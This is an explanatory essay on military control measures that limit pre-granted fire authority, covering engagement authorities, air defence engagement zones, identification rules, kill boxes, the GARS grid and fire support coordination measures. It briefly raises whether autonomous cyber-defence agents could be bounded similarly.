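# Engagement zones, kill boxes and airspace control measures as limits on fire authority granted in advance, and whether cyber-defence agents can be limited the same way

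## Fire authority granted in advance, and how control measures limit it

Pre-granted fire authority is permission to engage that a commander gives before a target appears, so that a unit needs no further approval if stated conditions hold. Armed forces use it where an attack could arrive before a unit could request and receive approval, above all in air and missile defence. They limit it with control measures, which are published lines, areas, volumes and rules that define what forces may do in a given place and with whom they must coordinate. These measures include engagement zones, which divide the sky among types of weapon; kill boxes, which make it easier to attack ground targets from the air; and routes that keep friendly aircraft away from friendly guns.

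An engagement in Qatar shows how little time an air defence crew can have. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base, which most personnel had already left. Caine (2025), chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* that about 44 soldiers stayed behind with two American batteries of Patriot surface-to-air missiles. The tactical director, the officer in charge of firing, was a lieutenant of 25 or 26. Towards sunset a higher headquarters ordered the batteries to point north. The crew outside turned a key that gave the lieutenant control of the missiles, and everyone waited, knowing they would have about 120 seconds to succeed or fail once the attack came. CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) reported no American or Qatari casualties, though Caine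 acknowledged reports that something had got through.

Caine did not describe the rules under which the crew fired. Headquarters had settled what it could beforehand (which crew, which direction, who held the key), and the lieutenant had to judge what was on the screen. That judgement was easier in one respect, since the warnings had begun that morning and a ballistic missile does not look much like an airliner. Most of the arrangements described below are for airspace shared by friendly jets, civil traffic and hostile aircraft, where the judgement is harder.

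### Who holds which authority

American doctrine divides the decision to shoot into separate authorities, which different people can hold. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) describes them in detail, though an April 2023 edition has since replaced it, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. Identification authority is the power to classify an unknown contact, for instance as friendly, hostile or neutral. Commit authority lets a headquarters prepare an engagement by sending a fighter to intercept or telling a missile unit to track a target. Engagement authority is the power to order or permit the attack itself. Even where one officer holds both commit and engagement authority, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the decision to engage as separate from the decision to commit.

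The separation allows the joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in an operation, to let local commanders scramble and track freely while keeping the decision to fire at a higher level, so that a junior headquarters does not widen a war by accident.

Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, who normally delegates it to the area air defence commander. That commander runs the defence of the whole theatre against aircraft and missiles, and may delegate the authority further to regional or sector commanders. Identification authority is delegated similarly, but whoever receives it must be able to identify contacts in real time, which requires sensors and data links as well as rank. The authority to fire the ground-based interceptors that protect the United States from ballistic missiles instead originates with the President.

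A third office, the airspace control authority, designs the airspace and coordinates everyone who uses it. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), it cannot approve, disapprove or deny another commander's operations, and disputes it cannot settle go to the joint force commander. Designing the airspace therefore gives it no power to fire or to forbid fire. In practice, one officer usually commands the air component, the air defence and the airspace, so these are separate functions more than separate people.

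### What makes a target hostile

Rules of engagement are orders that set out "when, where, how, and against whom force may be used" (Human Rights Watch, *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement*, 2026). American forces start from a standing set dated 2005, parts of which are secret, and each headquarters then tailors the rules to its own mission. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* compares these layers of rules to a Russian nesting doll. The card in a soldier's pocket fits inside the commander's rules, which fit inside the next commander's, through as many as nine levels. National policy, the needs of the mission and the law of armed conflict all shape the rules, but only the law sets minimum restrictions that no commander can loosen.

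The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) describes two grounds on which a target may be attacked. One is conduct, which covers hostile acts and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. Force used to impede the mission of US forces also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of that kind. "Imminent" here "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous", and whether force is imminent can be decided at any level of command.

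The other ground for attack is status. Once the proper authority declares a force hostile, units may attack its members on sight without waiting for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering or are out of the fight because of wounds or sickness.

Fire authority granted in advance works far better when targets are defined by status than by conduct. A staff officer can write "combat aircraft of country A" into an order a week ahead. But if the rule depends on hostile intent, someone watching the particular aircraft must still judge that intent from its behaviour, however early the rule was written.

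The *Operational Law Handbook* states that limits on force used to accomplish a mission never limit a commander's right and duty to defend the unit. A zone boundary or expiry time therefore binds a battery hunting for enemy aircraft, but does not bind it in the same way when it believes it is under attack. The handbook says the line between self-defence and mission accomplishment "is not always clear". A crew that mistakes an approaching aircraft for an attacker can exceed the limits set in advance while believing it has followed the rules.

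### Three questions that a control measure can answer

Three questions must be answered before anyone fires: whether the target is hostile and lawful to attack, whether this unit may fire at it, and whether the space is clear of friendly forces. People often confuse these questions, partly because one radio message or one line on a map can seem to answer all three. Each kind of control measure is designed mainly to answer one of them.

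| Measure | Question it mainly answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement, identification criteria | Is the target hostile and lawful to attack? | Which unit should fire, and who else is nearby |
| Delegated engagement authority, engagement zones | May this unit fire? | Whether this particular contact is hostile |
| Air corridors, restricted operations zones, no-fire areas | Is the space clear of friends? | Whether a contact outside them is an enemy |

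A battery with full authority to fire inside its zone may still be tracking an airliner, and even an aircraft that is certainly hostile may have a friendly fighter close behind it. Two other measures affect the decision to fire in such cases. The weapons control status, which is free, tight or hold, sets how readily a unit may fire. Automatic identification, which Patriot and some warships can perform without a person, helps classify aircraft but can mistake a friend for an enemy.

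Positive identification rests on physical evidence about the contact, such as a transponder reply, a radar signature or a pilot's visual sighting, while procedural identification rests on whether the contact follows the published rules of the airspace. An aircraft that flies its assigned route at the assigned height and time counts as friendly. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an aircraft that does not may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Leaving a corridor meant to protect friendly aircraft can therefore become evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and the pilots most at risk are friendly ones who are lost, late or flying damaged aircraft.

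In a mass raid of aircraft and cruise missiles, the doctrine allows commanders to rely on weaker identification, knowingly accepting a greater risk of hitting friendly forces so that fewer attackers get through. To limit that risk, NATO asks crews to check the results of electronic interrogation against at least one other source.

### Permissive and restrictive measures, and where they appear

A permissive control measure removes a coordination step. Inside a kill box, for example, an aircraft may attack ground targets with less consultation than usual. A restrictive measure adds a step or forbids fire outright, as a no-fire area does. Neither kind changes whether a target is lawful, though a permissive measure is easy to misread as declaring everything inside it an enemy.

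The American rules of engagement also use "permissive" and "restrictive", but in a slightly different sense. Measures that the President, the defence secretary or a theatre commander reserve for themselves are generally permissive, meaning that they allow a weapon or tactic that is otherwise prohibited, while those left to lower commanders are only restrictive. According to the *Operational Law Handbook*, where no such measure is in force, commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic, and reasonable force, without asking first.

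That default matters to a current political argument. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has attacked "stupid rules of engagement", which he sees as tying troops' hands. Just Security replies that the rules also enable force, by telling relatively junior commanders what they may do without asking. The reply is right about the structure of the rules, and Al Udeid is the sort of case it describes. But it does not settle whether a particular restriction in a particular war was wise, which was at least part of Hegseth's complaint.

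Several documents set out the measures for the people who must obey them. The airspace control authority drafts the airspace control plan, and the joint force commander approves it. The plan sets standing procedures, including how aircraft identify themselves and what happens when communications fail. The airspace control order specifies which volumes of airspace are active during a set period, where they are and when they take effect. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Airspace Control* (2014), the order goes out either alone or with the air tasking order, the daily schedule of air missions. The schedule's special instructions usually contain the rules of engagement and the current meaning of labels such as "hostile". A separate air defence plan gives the procedures for controlling weapons.

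These texts must agree with one another. The Joint Chiefs of Staff single out international air corridors, which civil aircraft, even an adversary's, may keep using until the competent body closes them. An air defence plan that treated such a corridor as enemy airspace would put those aircraft at risk of being shot down.

Publication has its own weak points. NATO lets operations centres and control units with the delegated power arrange changes directly with affected users before the formal order is updated. This is sensible in a fast battle, but for a while the airspace in force differs from the published version, and a unit that misses the call will work from the old one. Crews who aim by eye often cannot readily tell where a boundary runs, so American doctrine advises planners to put friendly corridors beyond the range of their weapons wherever possible.

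Outsiders can study this structure but can seldom see its contents, because mission-specific rules are usually classified and the US services restrict the distribution of their detailed joint manual, ALSSA's *Airspace Control* (2023).

### A formal statement of the envelope

The combined bounds within which an authority holds make up its envelope. Let P be the permitted places, T the permitted times and C the permitted classes of target. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the exclusions, such as no-fire areas and protected routes, and let I be the identification criteria, the evidence a unit must have before it treats a contact as hostile. A unit may fire on target x at time t only if:

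- position(x) is in P, t is in T, and class(x) is in C;
- x lies outside every exclusion X₁, …, Xₙ; and
- evidence(x) satisfies I.

A full envelope also caps the number of engagements and specifies the permitted action, but these three lines are the core. A new exclusion can only shrink the set of permitted shots. A permissive measure usually enlarges P or removes a coordination requirement that would otherwise apply in addition to the formula.

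The formula uses "only if" because meeting every condition does not oblige anyone to fire, and the law of armed conflict still requires feasible precautions for civilians. The formula does not apply to self-defence, as described above.

The conditions also differ in how reliably they can be established. A clock can establish T, and a good radar can nearly establish P, but class and identity have to be inferred from partial evidence. Every condition is applied to the track on the screen, which may not match the aircraft in the sky. None of the conditions specifies where debris from a shot will land, and a target can be inside P while its wreckage falls outside it. Caine recalled "a lot of metal flying around" at Al Udeid, from both interceptors and incoming missiles.

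Recent American rules on drones show that these terms can change. Until the turn of 2026, commanders of bases in the United States could engage a drone only inside the fence line. *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that new guidance removed that limit without stating exactly how far out the authority now reaches, so P grew by an unstated amount. The guidance also widened the test of hostility by making a threat in itself of unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility, which had not clearly met the test before.

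The change responded to a rise in reported incursions over military installations, from 230 in one year to about 420 in the next. But any sentry can check a limit set at the fence. Commanders now "are expected to coordinate" on action beyond it instead, an Army spokesperson told Breaking Defense, and coordination takes time that authority granted in advance is meant to save.

Cyber-defence agents, programs that detect network intrusions and respond without approval for each action, face the same shortage of time. Can their authority be limited in advance as reliably as a line on a map limits fire, when location on a network is hard to define and an action's effects may appear far from the machine where the agent took it?

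## Air defence engagement zones

A weapon engagement zone is a volume of airspace in which responsibility for engaging air threats normally rests with one type of weapon. For that weapon, the zone defines P, the permitted places, in the formula above. A fighter pilot and a missile crew who see the same intruder therefore already know which of them should engage it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want such engagements coordinated because otherwise both might shoot at the intruder, neither might, or somebody might hit a friendly, civil or neutral aircraft.

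The American and NATO definitions differ slightly. In the American definition, responsibility for engagements "rests with" a weapon. NATO describes the airspace as "normally reserved" for that weapon's engagements, which sounds more exclusive, although its entry for the fighter zone keeps the American wording. Both definitions include the word "normally", so a headquarters can still assign a target to another weapon.

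A zone assigns responsibility but does not settle a contact's identity, though one NATO measure, the weapons free zone, is nearly an exception. Planners put these zones around important sites other than air bases, and defenders there may fire at any target "not positively identified as friendly". This changes I, the identification criteria, by treating missing evidence as grounds to fire. Read literally, the rule would also permit fire on a lost civil aircraft, so safety depends on the rules of engagement and on keeping other traffic away. NATO therefore advises planners to route friendly aircraft around these zones.

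### The kinds of zone

The definitions contain no heights or distances, which planners set for each operation.

| Zone | Usual volume | Who is responsible | Coordination it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter | Above and beyond the reach of ground and ship defences | Fighters | Pilots need not settle with missile crews who takes each target |
| High-altitude missile | Over a defended area, reaching into space for some ballistic missile intercepts | High-altitude surface-to-air missiles | Crews need not wait for fighters to try first |
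| Low-altitude missile | Low and medium heights over a defended area | Low- to medium-altitude surface-to-air missiles | The same, lower down |
| Short-range air defence | Close around a unit or site, often inside a larger missile zone | Guns and short-range missiles | Crews need not pass each low target to a bigger battery |
| Joint | One volume that several weapons share | Fighters and missiles together | No handover at a boundary between them |
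| Base defence | Around a base | The base's own defences | The base commander need not refer each engagement to the theatre commander, if the order delegates that power |

Planners generally draw the missile zones first. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each zone must be large enough for the battery to engage a bomber before it releases its missiles, a drone before its sensors or weapons are in range of the defended site, and a ballistic missile before it manoeuvres or scatters its submunitions.

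Fighter zones support combat air patrols, usually of two to four armed fighters. A zone normally runs from the height that separates aeroplanes from helicopters up to the ceiling of the patrolling fighter or of the main enemy aircraft. The fighters' fuel and missile range also affect its boundaries. If a fighter zone and a missile zone overlap on the map, planners can stack one above the other. The fighter zone covers aircraft and cruise missiles but not ballistic missiles, so its definition already limits the class of target.

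Missile and fighter engagement zones have different strengths. Missile batteries work in all weather and can break up a mass attack before fighters have to meet it, while fighters can go wherever the attack comes. An enemy who faces both has to prepare for two different weapons.

A naval force centres its missile engagement zone on its most valuable ship, often an aircraft carrier, so the zone moves with that ship. The force defines the zone by height, range and bearing from a reference point, such as the ship itself. A pilot therefore needs to know the ship's current position as well as the zone's dimensions.

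A fighter chasing an intruder may reach the edge of the missile zone seconds before it can shoot. US Marine forces therefore overlap the fighter and missile zones in a crossover zone, where controllers pick the weapon that best suits the target. In NATO's naval version, a fighter in hot pursuit may enter a stretch of airspace beyond the missile zone to finish an interception, and the pilot must count down the seconds left before engaging.

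Drones have made the base defence zone more prominent. The U.S. Air Force doctrine advisory *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* describes a base commander receiving authority through the airspace control order to use the base's own weapons inside the zone. The advisory warns commanders of scattered airfields not to count on other forces to defend them. It also says the theatre's air defence commander should be ready to stop defenders from shooting down friendly drones, which are hard to tell from hostile ones.

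### Responsibility without permission

A battery can be responsible for a zone and still need permission for every shot. Fire authority can also be granted in advance for only some of the targets that might enter the zone. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, short-range units may decide for themselves to engage cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries may decide to engage ballistic missiles, but only the sector commander or someone higher may decide to engage enemy aircraft.

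The mode of control determines how that authority works from minute to minute:

- Under centralised control, the normal mode for engaging aircraft, the battery must request permission for each track.
- Under decentralised control, the higher headquarters watches and steps in only when it needs to, for instance to protect a friendly aircraft or stop two units from shooting at the same target.
- Autonomous operation begins when a unit has lost all contact with its headquarters. Its commander then takes full responsibility, under the rules and orders already in force.

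Compared with centralised control, decentralised control raises the chance of hitting an enemy as soon as it comes within range, but also raises the chance of hitting a friend.

### Why a shared zone needs better identification

Separate zones help missile crews identify aircraft. If planners keep friendly fighters out of the missile zone except in marked corridors, a fast jet elsewhere in that zone is probably not friendly. In a joint engagement zone the missile crew loses that clue, because friendly fighters may be anywhere in the zone and are likely to be close to the aircraft the crew wants to hit.

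As a rough illustration, suppose the defenders mistake one friendly aircraft in a hundred for an enemy. If two friendly aircraft a day stray outside the corridors of a missile zone, the expected number of mistakes is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a day, or one every 50 days. If the missiles instead share their airspace with 40 friendly fighter flights a day, the expected number is 0.4 a day, or one every two and a half days. To return to the earlier rate, the defenders would have to cut their error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. Real errors are less regular, since one wrong transponder code can affect a whole squadron.

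The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a joint zone only when commanders are highly confident in the shared radar picture and can keep missiles from targeting friendly fighters. If controllers are not tracking and directing the friendly aircraft, every weapon system in the zone must be able to tell enemy, neutral and friendly aircraft apart by itself. Otherwise, commanders should return to separate zones.

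Yet the same doctrine lists circumstances that may call for a joint zone, and some of them are likely to make the air picture worse. One is an attack by low-flying cruise missiles, when every available weapon may be needed and the commander accepts some risk to friendly aircraft. Another is a shortage of defenders. The commander may therefore want a joint zone most when confidence in the air picture is lowest. It helps a little if fighters take mainly aircraft and the batteries take mainly missiles.

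NATO's navies normally use separate zones, and share the airspace only when the air picture and communications are reliable and coordination is of a high standard. Even then, they may keep separate zones drawn up but inactive in case conditions get worse. Another method is to place a protection zone around each friendly ship and aircraft and share the airspace outside, but this can protect only the friendly ships and aircraft whose positions the defenders know.

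### Measures that protect friendly aircraft

Friendly aircraft have to cross these zones on the way out and back. NATO divides the journey among several kinds of route. A safe lane connects the air base to the wider network. A transit corridor then leads through the rear area, and a transit route leads through the forward area, where the front-line air defences are. Aircraft supporting ground troops may fly the last leg along a temporary minimum-risk route. These routes mainly reduce the risk of friendly fire and offer no protection from enemy missiles.

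Pilots often switch off their transponders at a published line on the way to a target and switch them on again at another line on the way back. Between the two lines a friendly aircraft does not answer interrogation, so defenders rely more on its route, height and timing to identify it.

A restricted operations zone instead limits who may use a volume of airspace. Planners put one around a refuelling orbit, a parachute drop or an artillery shoot, so that other aircraft stay out or ask before entering.

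Two measures with similar names divide airspace by height. The coordinating altitude is the height at which one controlling organisation hands over to another, for instance from the air component to an army headquarters. Aeroplanes normally stay above the coordination level, leaving the air below it to helicopters and, increasingly, drones. Anyone who flies or fires through either height should coordinate with the controllers concerned.

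Some planners have begun to call the crowded layer below the coordinating altitude the "air littoral". The U.S. Air Force rejects the term because, it says, all airspace already has an owner and existing doctrine is sufficient. But that doctrine has large gaps. The Air Force's own list of open questions includes whether a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target, counts as an aircraft or as fire, and who has the authority to prevent friendly fire when manned aircraft, drones and artillery compete for the same space.

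When air traffic and gunfire are too dense for separate measures, the airspace control authority can set up a high-density airspace control zone and normally let the ground commander control access to it. American forces did this for the second battle of Fallujah, in Iraq, in November 2004. The zone was 30 nautical miles across and 30,000 feet high, over a city about five miles square. A Marine air support centre, working beside the division's headquarters, controlled the top 5,000 feet. Below that, the controllers who direct air strikes for ground troops were in charge, with helicopters at or below 5,000 feet and aeroplanes at or above 9,000 feet. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this let the ground commander clear airspace quickly for artillery and air strikes.

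Flight routes can make identification easier or harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2014 that when drones use the coordination level and the army's standard flight routes, air defenders find it harder to tell friend from foe. In its 2024 text, NATO claims nearly the opposite, that the same practice helps them. Both can be true, because a published route helps defenders as long as only friendly aircraft follow it but misleads them once an enemy has learned where it runs. Small drones make that deception easier because they often return a weak radar signal.

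### Procedural and positive control

Every measure described so far can work through procedural control, in which aircraft stay apart by following published routes, heights and times. Under positive control, a controller with radar and radio identifies each aircraft, tracks it continuously and tells it where to go.

Positive control is safer and makes better use of crowded airspace, but it needs radars, controllers and working communications, which an enemy can jam or attack through computer networks. Procedural control needs much less equipment, is harder to disrupt, and suits quiet airspace and areas without radar coverage. Most operations use a mixture, and plans for positive control should include procedures to fall back on when a radar or radio link fails.

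Controllers cannot steer other traffic around cruise missiles in real time because the missiles are too hard to track. Planners therefore have to give the missiles their own corridors in advance and keep other aircraft out.

Commanders also decide how much risk each kind of airspace user should bear. Under a sample table in NATO's doctrine, no military system may ever put civil aviation at risk. Artillery shells may pass as close as 1 km to a manned military helicopter or 2 km to a manned military aeroplane, but only when troops are in contact with the enemy and the ground commander approves.

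Positive control works only on aircraft that cooperate. Controllers can track an intruder that does not answer the radio, but they cannot control it. Positive control still lets them know reliably where their own aircraft are, which narrows down what any remaining contact could be.

### A track that crosses a boundary

Suppose an air base lies at the centre of a missile zone 60 km in radius, with a fighter zone beyond it to the east. A corridor runs west through both zones to the base. Returning friendly aircraft switch on their transponders at a line 75 km from the base. Two fighters are on patrol. The sector commander holds identification and engagement authority for aircraft, and the missile battery is under centralised control. The distances are illustrative.

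At 14:20 radar shows an unidentified aircraft 90 km from the base and about 12 km north of the corridor, approaching at 15 km a minute. A friendly strike jet is in the corridor, 95 km from the base. The intruder is in the fighter zone, so the fighters would engage it, but nobody may fire yet because it has not been identified. The sector commander can send the fighters to look at it and tell the battery to track it. The intruder has not answered interrogation, but this proves little because the friendly jet's transponder is still off too. The jet can be recognised as friendly only because it matches a published route, height and time.

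By 14:21 the intruder is at 75 km and the fighters are close. The fighters may fire if a pilot sees an enemy bomber and the sector commander declares it hostile and orders the attack. No one may fire if the pilot sees an airliner. The battery might have the range to hit the intruder, but the intruder is outside its zone and has two friendly fighters beside it. The pilot's report has to reach the sector commander within a minute, before the intruder crosses the boundary.

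At 14:22 the intruder crosses into the battery's zone. Responsibility passes to the battery and the fighters turn away, unless planners have provided a crossover zone. Crossing the boundary does not establish what the intruder is, so the battery still may not fire if the pilot could not identify it. If the pilot did identify a bomber, the battery may fire on the sector commander's order once the fighters are clear, provided the identification appears on the battery's screen, attached to the right track. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that units do not all see the same identification data, because their data links and displays differ.

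Suppose the intruder is still unidentified. By 14:23 it has turned into the corridor and is flying a kilometre behind the strike jet, at the same height. The jet's transponder is answering and the intruder's is not. Judged by route, height and time alone, both aircraft look friendly. American planners can post fighters to check returning strike groups for enemies following them, but here the fighters have left. The battery may fire only on the sector commander's order and only at the silent aircraft. The commander must first know whether that aircraft is an enemy or a damaged friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, and whether the radar can track it separately from the jet. Asking the strike pilot how many aircraft are in the formation might settle the first question. NATO's newest transponder standard, Mode 5, also offers a "lethal interrogation" just before firing, which crews may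 use to stop a shot at a friend but not to identify the target.

At 14:24 the battery loses all contact with its headquarters. The battery commander may now decide to fire under the existing rules of engagement, weapons control status and earlier orders, but has less information than the sector commander had a minute before. The crew may defend themselves if the intruder attacks the battery, but it is less certain that they may fire to protect the base. The U.S. Air Force notes that self-defence "may or may not extend to defense of others" and leaves the answer to the operation's special instructions.

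A joint engagement zone would have required no handover at 14:22. The sector commander could have kept the fighters on the intruder and had them inspect whatever joined the strike jet in the corridor. But the battery would also have been free to engage if ordered, so at 14:21 its crew would have had to distinguish two friendly fighters from the aircraft those fighters were approaching.

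## Kill boxes and other fire support coordination measures

Engagement zones divide responsibility for targets in the air. For targets on the ground, commanders use fire support coordination measures, which are lines and areas that mark where aircrew and gunners may fire freely, where they must ask first and where they may not fire. The best known is the kill box, which combines an area on the ground with the block of airspace above it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019), aircraft may attack surface targets inside a kill box without further coordination with the commander who set it up, and without a controller directing each attack.

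In close air support, which is air attack near friendly troops, the ground commander decides whether an aircraft may release a weapon, and normally acts through a trained controller who clears the pilot to attack. Air interdiction happens farther away, where pilots do not have to fit each attack around the movements of friendly troops. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020; a newer edition appeared in October 2024), commanders may delegate the release decision for interdiction to the aircrew. A kill box marks where and when aircrews can operate this way.

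In close air support, Type 3 control gives permission in advance. The controller sets limits, such as a time, a boundary, an attack heading or a set of targets, and gives a "blanket" clearance for several attacks within them, but can still call the attacks off. A Marine air controller gave this kind of clearance before American aircraft attacked Marines at Nasiriyah, Iraq, in 2003.

### From map squares to permission to fire

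*Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the term "kill box" to the late 1970s, when planners in South Korea and West Germany drew grids to control airspace quickly. They called the squares kill boxes and used them to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery.

In the 1991 Gulf War the air component used kill boxes to attack Iraqi ground forces well ahead of coalition troops. Each box measured 30 minutes of latitude by 30 minutes of longitude, or 30 nautical miles (56 km) from north to south and somewhat less from east to west. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) describes these boxes as mainly a way to keep aircraft apart. Pilots known as killer scouts passed on target information and kept the aircraft within a box out of one another's way.

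American planners used the same squares over Kosovo and in the first operations in Afghanistan. In 2002, before the invasion of Iraq, the air forces of US Central Command named every square in the theatre a "kill box" and divided each one into nine keypads, each measuring 10 nautical miles on a side. The name alone no longer implied permission to attack. Aircraft carried out interdiction only in an "open" box, where the land forces had agreed not to fire artillery or rockets above a set height. Other boxes served only as map references, so a controller could tell a pilot to go to "kill box 18I for refueling".

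After the invasion, reviewers wanted to separate place names from permission to fire, and the first multi-service kill box manual did so in June 2005. The manual classed the kill box as a fire support coordination measure for the first time and reserved it for interdiction. Place names came from a separate grid, so a pilot who needed fuel would now go to "cell 18I".

The services revised the manual in 2009, 2014 and 2018. The October 2022 edition, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so its detailed procedures are not public. Joint doctrine and articles by people who worked on the manual outline them.

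### The grid

The separate grid is now the Global Area Reference System, or GARS. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes maps for the American armed forces, developed it in 2005 and got it approved by that December, according to Nault's *NGA Introduces Global Area Reference System*. It covers the whole world with areas of three sizes. The distances below are for latitude 33° north, close to Baghdad's.

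| Area | Example | Minutes of arc | North–south by east–west |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 449LG | 30 × 30 | 55 × 47 km |
| Quadrant | 449LG3 | 15 × 15 | 28 × 23 km |
| Keypad | 449LG35 | 5 × 5 | 9.2 × 7.8 km |

The three digits give the half-degree strip, counted eastwards from the 180th meridian, and the two letters give the half-degree band, counted northwards from the South Pole. The sixth character identifies the quadrant, and the seventh identifies one of nine keypads within it, arranged like the buttons on a telephone. In 449LG35, an area south-west of Baghdad, the 3 means the south-western quadrant and the 5 means its middle keypad.

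A cell at this latitude covers about 2,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Luxembourg, and a keypad covers about 72. Both get narrower towards the poles. The Civil Air Patrol's *Global Area Reference System (GARS)* gives a sample code for a spot off Alaska at about 70° north, where a keypad is 9 km from north to south but 3 km from east to west.

A shared grid makes a permission quick to pass on because everyone concerned already has the map. Seven characters identify any keypad on Earth, whereas listing its four corners to the nearest minute would take 44 characters. Before GARS, the regional commands used grids that did not match, so in a war that crossed the border between two commands' regions, the same area could have had two names.

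Short codes also make some errors hard to notice. At Baghdad's latitude, a wrong third digit moves the box by at least 47 km, which somebody will probably question, but a wrong last digit may move it by only 8 km. Grid lines, unlike rivers or roads, are invisible from a cockpit, so under the 2005 manual planners could instead draw a box along clear terrain features or as a circle around a point.

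Nault cautions that GARS is not meant for navigation or targeting. A GARS code identifies the area where the permission applies, and the crew must find the target's position by other means.

### Blue boxes, purple boxes and the joint fires area

The 2005 manual divided kill boxes into two types. In a blue box, only aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination. A purple box also allows artillery and other indirect fire from the surface, usually with a minimum height for aircraft and a maximum height for shells.

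A blue box is simpler to run, but the ground commander gives up artillery fire there while it is open. A purple box lets both aircraft and artillery fire if each stays within its assigned heights. If aircraft must stay above 6,000 metres, for example, and shells must peak below 5,000, a battery can fire under the aircraft without calling the pilots. But rockets that climb higher than 5,000 metres would need separate coordination. A pilot would also have to ask before descending below 6,000 metres for a better look at a vehicle, so the limit that protects the aircraft makes the target harder to identify.

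As the first manual neared completion in February 2005, the Pentagon's test office began a study of how to improve kill boxes. The study team developed an alternative without colours, the joint fires area, which consisted only of the area where the commander wanted effects and the airspace needed to keep users apart. Neuenswander and colleagues estimate the team's draft manual kept about 85% of the information in the 2005 kill box manual, so the change was smaller than the new name suggests. The draft added detail on the coordinator's duties, who could set up an area and who controlled the forces in it.

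The joint fires area, which dropped the kill box's two colours, needed new software that was not due until 2009. In May 2008 the services' experts decided not to base a manual on an untested program. They adopted the best of the joint fires area's procedures and recommended GARS as the grid, but kept the name "kill box" and the two colours. US forces in Korea instead used a local version of the joint fires area that stacked several layers, each with a colour for its height band.

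### Opening, running and closing a box

Suppose an enemy armoured column is moving through area 449LG35, 40 km ahead of a division's leading troops. The column is still short of the fire support coordination line, so the land commander controls attacks on surface targets there. Without a kill box or a similar measure, the land commander must approve each air strike in near real time.

Staff identify the need for a kill box through the normal targeting process. The land commander, whom the air attacks support, sets it up after consulting the higher, lower, supporting and affected headquarters. Most of the coordination happens at this stage. Staff must find out whether special forces are hiding in the area and whether a neighbouring unit plans to fire through it, and they must check the no-strike list of protected places and the list of restricted targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that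 civilians may die if staff fail to turn these lists into measures on the map.

To open the box, the headquarters announces its type, start time and duration by voice and data link. Fillman and DeFore report that the group revising the manual also wanted every box on the airspace control order, because it would otherwise be very difficult to make sure everyone knew about it. At the start of past large campaigns, headquarters issued up to 12 updates to that order a day, or one every two hours. An armoured column can travel a long way in two hours, so the manual includes options for targets that leave no time for an update.

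For years, however, the order could not show a kill box as such. The 2005 manual assumed that the services would add the new measure to their command systems. The defence agency in charge of message formats created a code for it, KILLBX, shortened to fit a six-character limit. But the Air Force had decided to replace the system that produces the order, and stopped paying for major upgrades to the old one. The replacement was still not in service in 2022, so the order kept a 2004 message format that lacked the code.

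Units in the field improvised. The manual's writers discovered the problem only in 2020, after the 2014 and 2018 editions had given instructions that the computers could not carry out. In December 2021 testers confirmed a way to send a kill box in the old format. Fillman and DeFore conclude that "any assumed, and not tested, digital linkage represents risk".

Aircraft on their way to the box usually talk to a control aircraft. For an attack short of the fire support coordination line, they then contact the air support operations centre, which works with the ground forces and can give them the latest information. The 2009 manual added a kill box coordinator, whose job probably resembles that of the killer scouts of 1991.

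The handover matters because the crew has been out of touch with events on the ground. In March 2002 American forces in Afghanistan began Operation Anaconda, a large ground attack, without an air support operations centre. According to the U.S. Air Force, airborne controllers often had to update targets, set priorities and keep aircraft apart by themselves, while attack aircraft used time and fuel looking for information that the centre would normally have passed on.

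An open kill box also restricts ground units and aircraft that are not taking part, which must stay out of it. If the division advances faster than planned, it cannot enter 449LG35 until the commander shrinks, moves or closes the box.

Once the box closes, air strikes need approval again and other users can return to the airspace. When any such measure changes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the operations staff to announce the time of the change and then confirm with every liaison officer that the announcement has gone out. In the 2021 test, staff at every level still had to track by hand whether each box was open for fire and who could use its airspace.

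Missing the message that a kill box has closed is more dangerous than missing the message that it has opened, because the crew may bomb troops who have just moved in, rather than only lose a chance to attack. A published end time limits this danger, but only if the troops wait until then to enter.

### The neighbouring lines and areas

Other measures do part of the kill box's work, or protect what a kill box might endanger.

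| Measure | What it permits | Who sets it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill box | Air attack on surface targets without further coordination; surface fire too, if purple | The commander whom the attacks support | Aircraft in the box, from friendly surface fire; outsiders, by keeping them out |
| Fire support coordination line | Quick attack on targets beyond the line, in coordination with affected headquarters | Land or amphibious commander | Troops short of the line, and the land commander's plans |
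| Coordinated fire line | Surface-to-surface fire beyond the line at any time, within the headquarters' own boundaries | Usually a brigade or division commander | Troops short of the line |
| Free-fire area | Fire by any weapon without further coordination | Usually a division commander or higher | Nothing inside it; gives aircraft a place to drop unused bombs |
| Restrictive fire area | Only fire that stays within stated restrictions, unless the headquarters agrees to more | Usually a battalion or higher | Whatever the restrictions cover |
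| No-fire area | No fire, with two exceptions | A unit of any size | People and places inside it |

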